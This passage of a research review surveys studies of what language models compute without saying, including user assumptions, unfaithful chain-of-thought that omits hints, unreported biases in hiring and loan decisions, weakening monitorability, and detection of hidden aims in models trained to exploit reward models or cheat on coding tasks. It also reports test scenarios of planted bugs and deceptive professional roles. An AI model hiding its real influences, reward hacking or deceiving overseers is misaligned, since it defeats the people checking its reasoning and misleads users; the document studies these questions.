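Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, apparently because it has assumed the user is French. To measure such assumptions, the researchers add requests whose answers depend on them, such as where to renew a driving licence, and have another language model judge which assumptions each reply reflects.

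They also trained a decoder, a copy of the model that receives its internal states and answers questions about the user. In real conversations with people, the decoder for Llama-3.1-8B gave the gender the model later assumed in 73% of cases, and the user's actual gender in 61%. The decoder read the states before the request that revealed the assumption, so the model may already have inferred a gender without being asked. But because the decoder started as a copy of the model, it may have made the same guess itself from the same traces of the conversation.

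Changing the states gave better evidence. Choi and colleagues adjusted them until the decoder predicted a different gender or country, and the model's replies shifted towards the new one. This worked well only with a decoder that read every layer. A decoder that read a single middle layer predicted the model's assumptions about as well, but changes made through it affected the replies much less.

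Models also use stereotypes to infer who a user is. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a group. When they were, the internal states of three models often indicated that group, especially for gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when the user had stated a different identity, such as when a user who said he was a man asked about designing clothes. The researchers read the states by inserting the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or another attribute), so the models may have made the inference only when they reached those words.

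Assumptions about what a user wants may matter more than assumptions about who they are. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. They asked models to describe the likely state of mind of people who had posted online to ask whether they were in the wrong. The phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions. They also had models score such assumptions, and trained probes to predict the scores from the models' internal states. Shifting those states along the probes' directions made replies more or less sycophantic.

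One of the nine assumptions the researchers scored had the opposite effect from what they expected. Pushing a model towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made it more sycophantic, so the labels may not describe the directions exactly. To train the probes, the researchers had also asked for the assumptions. Their results are good evidence that states associated with these assumptions can affect replies, but weaker evidence that models form the assumptions unasked.

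The fourth condition is doubtful for facts about the user, because models don't reliably state these facts when asked. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B directly for a user's gender, it answered correctly 26% of the time in its own words and 6% of the time as a multiple-choice question, while the decoder was right 47% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that some models avoided stating a user's demographic details even when the user had provided them. If a model doesn't state an assumption even when asked, the assumption is part of the oversight gap, but not because it was unrequested.

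### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning narrows the gap only if it includes what influenced the answer. Researchers call this faithfulness, and they often test it by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. When the model follows the hint, they check whether it acknowledges this in its reasoning. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

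Young gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so poor faithfulness isn't universal. Models least often acknowledged hints that invited them to be consistent with an earlier answer (35.5%). The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

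Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases from the same experiment.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who reads only the answers would miss the hint in about two thirds of cases, and someone who also reads the reasoning would miss it in about one eighth. The one-eighth figure may be too low, since the keywords include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in reasoning for other reasons. It may also be too high, because the search misses paraphrases. The hint probably had no influence in some of these cases, because Young included every answer that matched the hint's wrong option, and a model can choose that option without the hint.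 Mentioning a hint is also easier than admitting to relying on it, which may be why these figures look better than the ones in *Lie to Me*.

In these experiments the hint is in the prompt, so the model has little to derive. They therefore provide evidence about the third condition but little about the first. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested influences that can require an inference, such as what a name suggests about a job applicant's ethnicity. A language model proposed factors that might affect a decision, and the researchers created pairs of applications that differed in only one factor. They counted a factor as an unreported bias if it shifted decisions significantly and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

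Four of the seven models had interview rates 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points higher when the name suggested that the applicant was Black. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 points higher when one added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In one pair, it reasoned that the applicant's debt was enough to reject one version of the application, but that good credit outweighed the same level of debt in the other.

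These effects are small, and for a third of the detected biases, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. An effect of 3 points could still matter in a system that handles thousands of applications. The findings meet the second and third conditions more clearly than most evidence in this area. They plausibly meet the fourth too, since a model told to consider an applicant's religion would presumably write about it. But it is uncertain whether the model drew a conclusion about the applicant, because the name could have shifted the decision through a direct association, without the model representing the applicant's ethnicity as such.

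### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

A model may not use much of what a probe or lens can read in its states. In Merin's experiments, a country's name was readable at positions where replacing it had no effect. The number of decoded judgements is therefore a poor estimate of how many hidden influences there are on the model's behaviour.

Overseers also can't see much of the work that models do on request. When asked a question, some models settle on an answer before they begin their written reasoning. Unrequested computation adds to an oversight gap that would exist without it, and nobody knows how much of the gap it accounts for.

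Difficult tasks also force models to write, because a transformer has a limited number of layers and a sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, makes this argument, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes it. The 2026 paper defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as written reasoning, and calculates upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models.

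Computing results early doesn't get around this limit in an ordinary transformer, because later tokens can use a result only in layers above the one that produced it. However long the text is, a chain of calculation that starts at an early token still has to finish by the top layer, unless the model writes something down along the way. A model reading a long report can therefore reach many short, separate conclusions, but it can't work out a long hidden plan in which each step depends on the last.

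The argument is much less reassuring about short judgements. Recognizing a test, or guessing that a user wants reassurance, may take few enough steps to fit easily within the limit. Short judgements also seem to be the ones models are most likely to make unasked.

Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that models that predict text better before further training also reason better without written steps. Some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. The report concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though it calls its measures imperfect.

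In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found that developers were already reporting that newer models were harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI said this was substantially true of GPT-6 Astra, which could also do many more tasks than earlier models without written reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. According to news reports that OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed, GPT-6 Astra runs through some of its layers repeatedly, which would let it do more computation before it has to write.

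The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view after testing models before their release, reporting in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. None of these reports separates requested from unrequested computation. A model that can compute more without writing it out could do more of both, so the reports show that the gap between what models compute and what they write is growing, but not that unrequested computation is the cause.

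Early judgements may even help overseers who can read a model's internal states, because they can appear before the model acts. The Anthropic researchers tested the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in reward models (the programs that score replies during training) and to hide this aim. "Reward" or "bias" was often among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The simpler logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the trained model.

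In a second model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the method found words such as "fake" and "secretly" in the internal states at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. The researchers knew what was wrong with both models, which made it easier to choose the words to look for. They also warn that a well-practised behaviour might not involve such words. If the method does work on unknown problems, these unrequested judgements could make oversight easier for people who can read a model's internal states, but harder for those who see only its text, as outside overseers of commercial models usually do.

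### When a model withholds the result

A model that refuses to answer may still have worked out the answer. In one informal test, a researcher asked a model for the median of lists such as 23, 15, 33, 30, 25, 21 and 28. When the prompt added that the answer would help the user carry out a harmful plan, the model refused. Probes predicted the median about equally well in both cases.

This is weak evidence. The researcher gave no accuracy figures, and a probe could come close to the median by averaging the seven numbers. The prompt also asked for the median, so even if the model calculated it, the calculation was requested and only the answer was withheld.

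The same researcher ran a more careful experiment on a behaviour that training had removed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was first trained to use the word "surprise" or a related word in its explanations whenever an invented user profile satisfied a complicated rule, then trained to stop. Probes detected whether a profile satisfied the rule with 74% accuracy in the original model, 100% once it had learned the behaviour, and about 90% after the behaviour had disappeared. After much longer training, accuracy was still about 85%. Some trace of the computation seems to have remained after the model stopped using it, but it's unclear how much of the computation 90% accuracy represents.

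In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention a concept, for example by asking for a description of the Arctic without white bears. Llama-3.1-8B did not mention the concept, but at the tokens associated with it, a probe's average score for the concept's presence was 0.88 in an early layer. The score was 0.87 when the prompt asked for the concept and 0.07 when the prompt did not refer to it.

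The obvious explanation is that the prompt itself introduces the concept, since "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear". The score was still 0.56 when the prompt only described the concept, but a description introduces it too. With the prohibition, the models' descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than without it, by 0.012 on a measure of similarity. Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational and don't claim that the persisting representation causes this difference. The study shows that a concept remains readable after a prohibition, but it doesn't show that a hidden calculation continues, because the models didn't have to derive anything.

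In an experiment on Claude, researchers found something closer to an unrequested judgement. They told it to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude copied every sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept nearly always appeared among the lens's top five words. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. Neither appeared when the researchers told Claude to think about the concept.

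Nobody had asked Claude to assess its own success, and the copied sentence showed no sign of such an assessment. But the researchers acknowledge that the words may be a response to the difficult instruction rather than to an actual failure. The words also had no visible effect on the output, so this example does not meet the second condition.

### Training what a model would say if interrupted

The same researchers found a way to change what a model works out but does not say. In counterfactual reflection training, they teach a model what to say if someone interrupts it to ask for its thoughts, then test it without interrupting. They hoped that preparing for the question would lead the model to use the relevant ideas even when nobody asked.

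Researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, stopping it at a random point in each. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task. They then trained the model on these examples with the principles removed, calculating the loss only on the reflection.

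The loss therefore never directly trained the model to behave better during the task. It could change the model's states during the task only because the later reflection used them, which is pre-caching, or because other positions share the same weights.

The researchers ran two tests of honesty. In the first, the model summarized the progress of an agent that had planted a software bug after failing to find a real one. In the second, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. A language model scored the replies from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception. The researchers then removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more prominent in the lens after training.

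| Test | Model | Score | Score with words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planted bug | After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden aim | After reflection training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the words undid most of the trained model's improvement and did not affect the original model. On the second test, removing them made both models worse, but the trained model was still far more honest than the original, so much of its improvement there must come from something other than the chosen words.

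This is probably the closest anyone has come to showing that making a question more likely leads a model to prepare its answer unasked, and it seems to meet all four conditions. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent before the model replied, and removing them changed its behaviour. Training had taught the model to write a reflection on request, but it never wrote one during the tests. The hidden influence improved the model's behaviour but made oversight harder, because an overseer reading the text would see a more honest reply without seeing what had made it more honest.

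The experiment used one small model and two tests, and the researchers don't know how broadly the method works or whether it can instil anything more specific than a concern for ethics. The training may have made the model think about ethics in general, without teaching it to prepare for an interruption. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a second copy on the same reflections but block the gradient from the reflection to the states of the preceding task. If that copy became equally honest, the result could be explained without assuming that the model prepares for the interruption.
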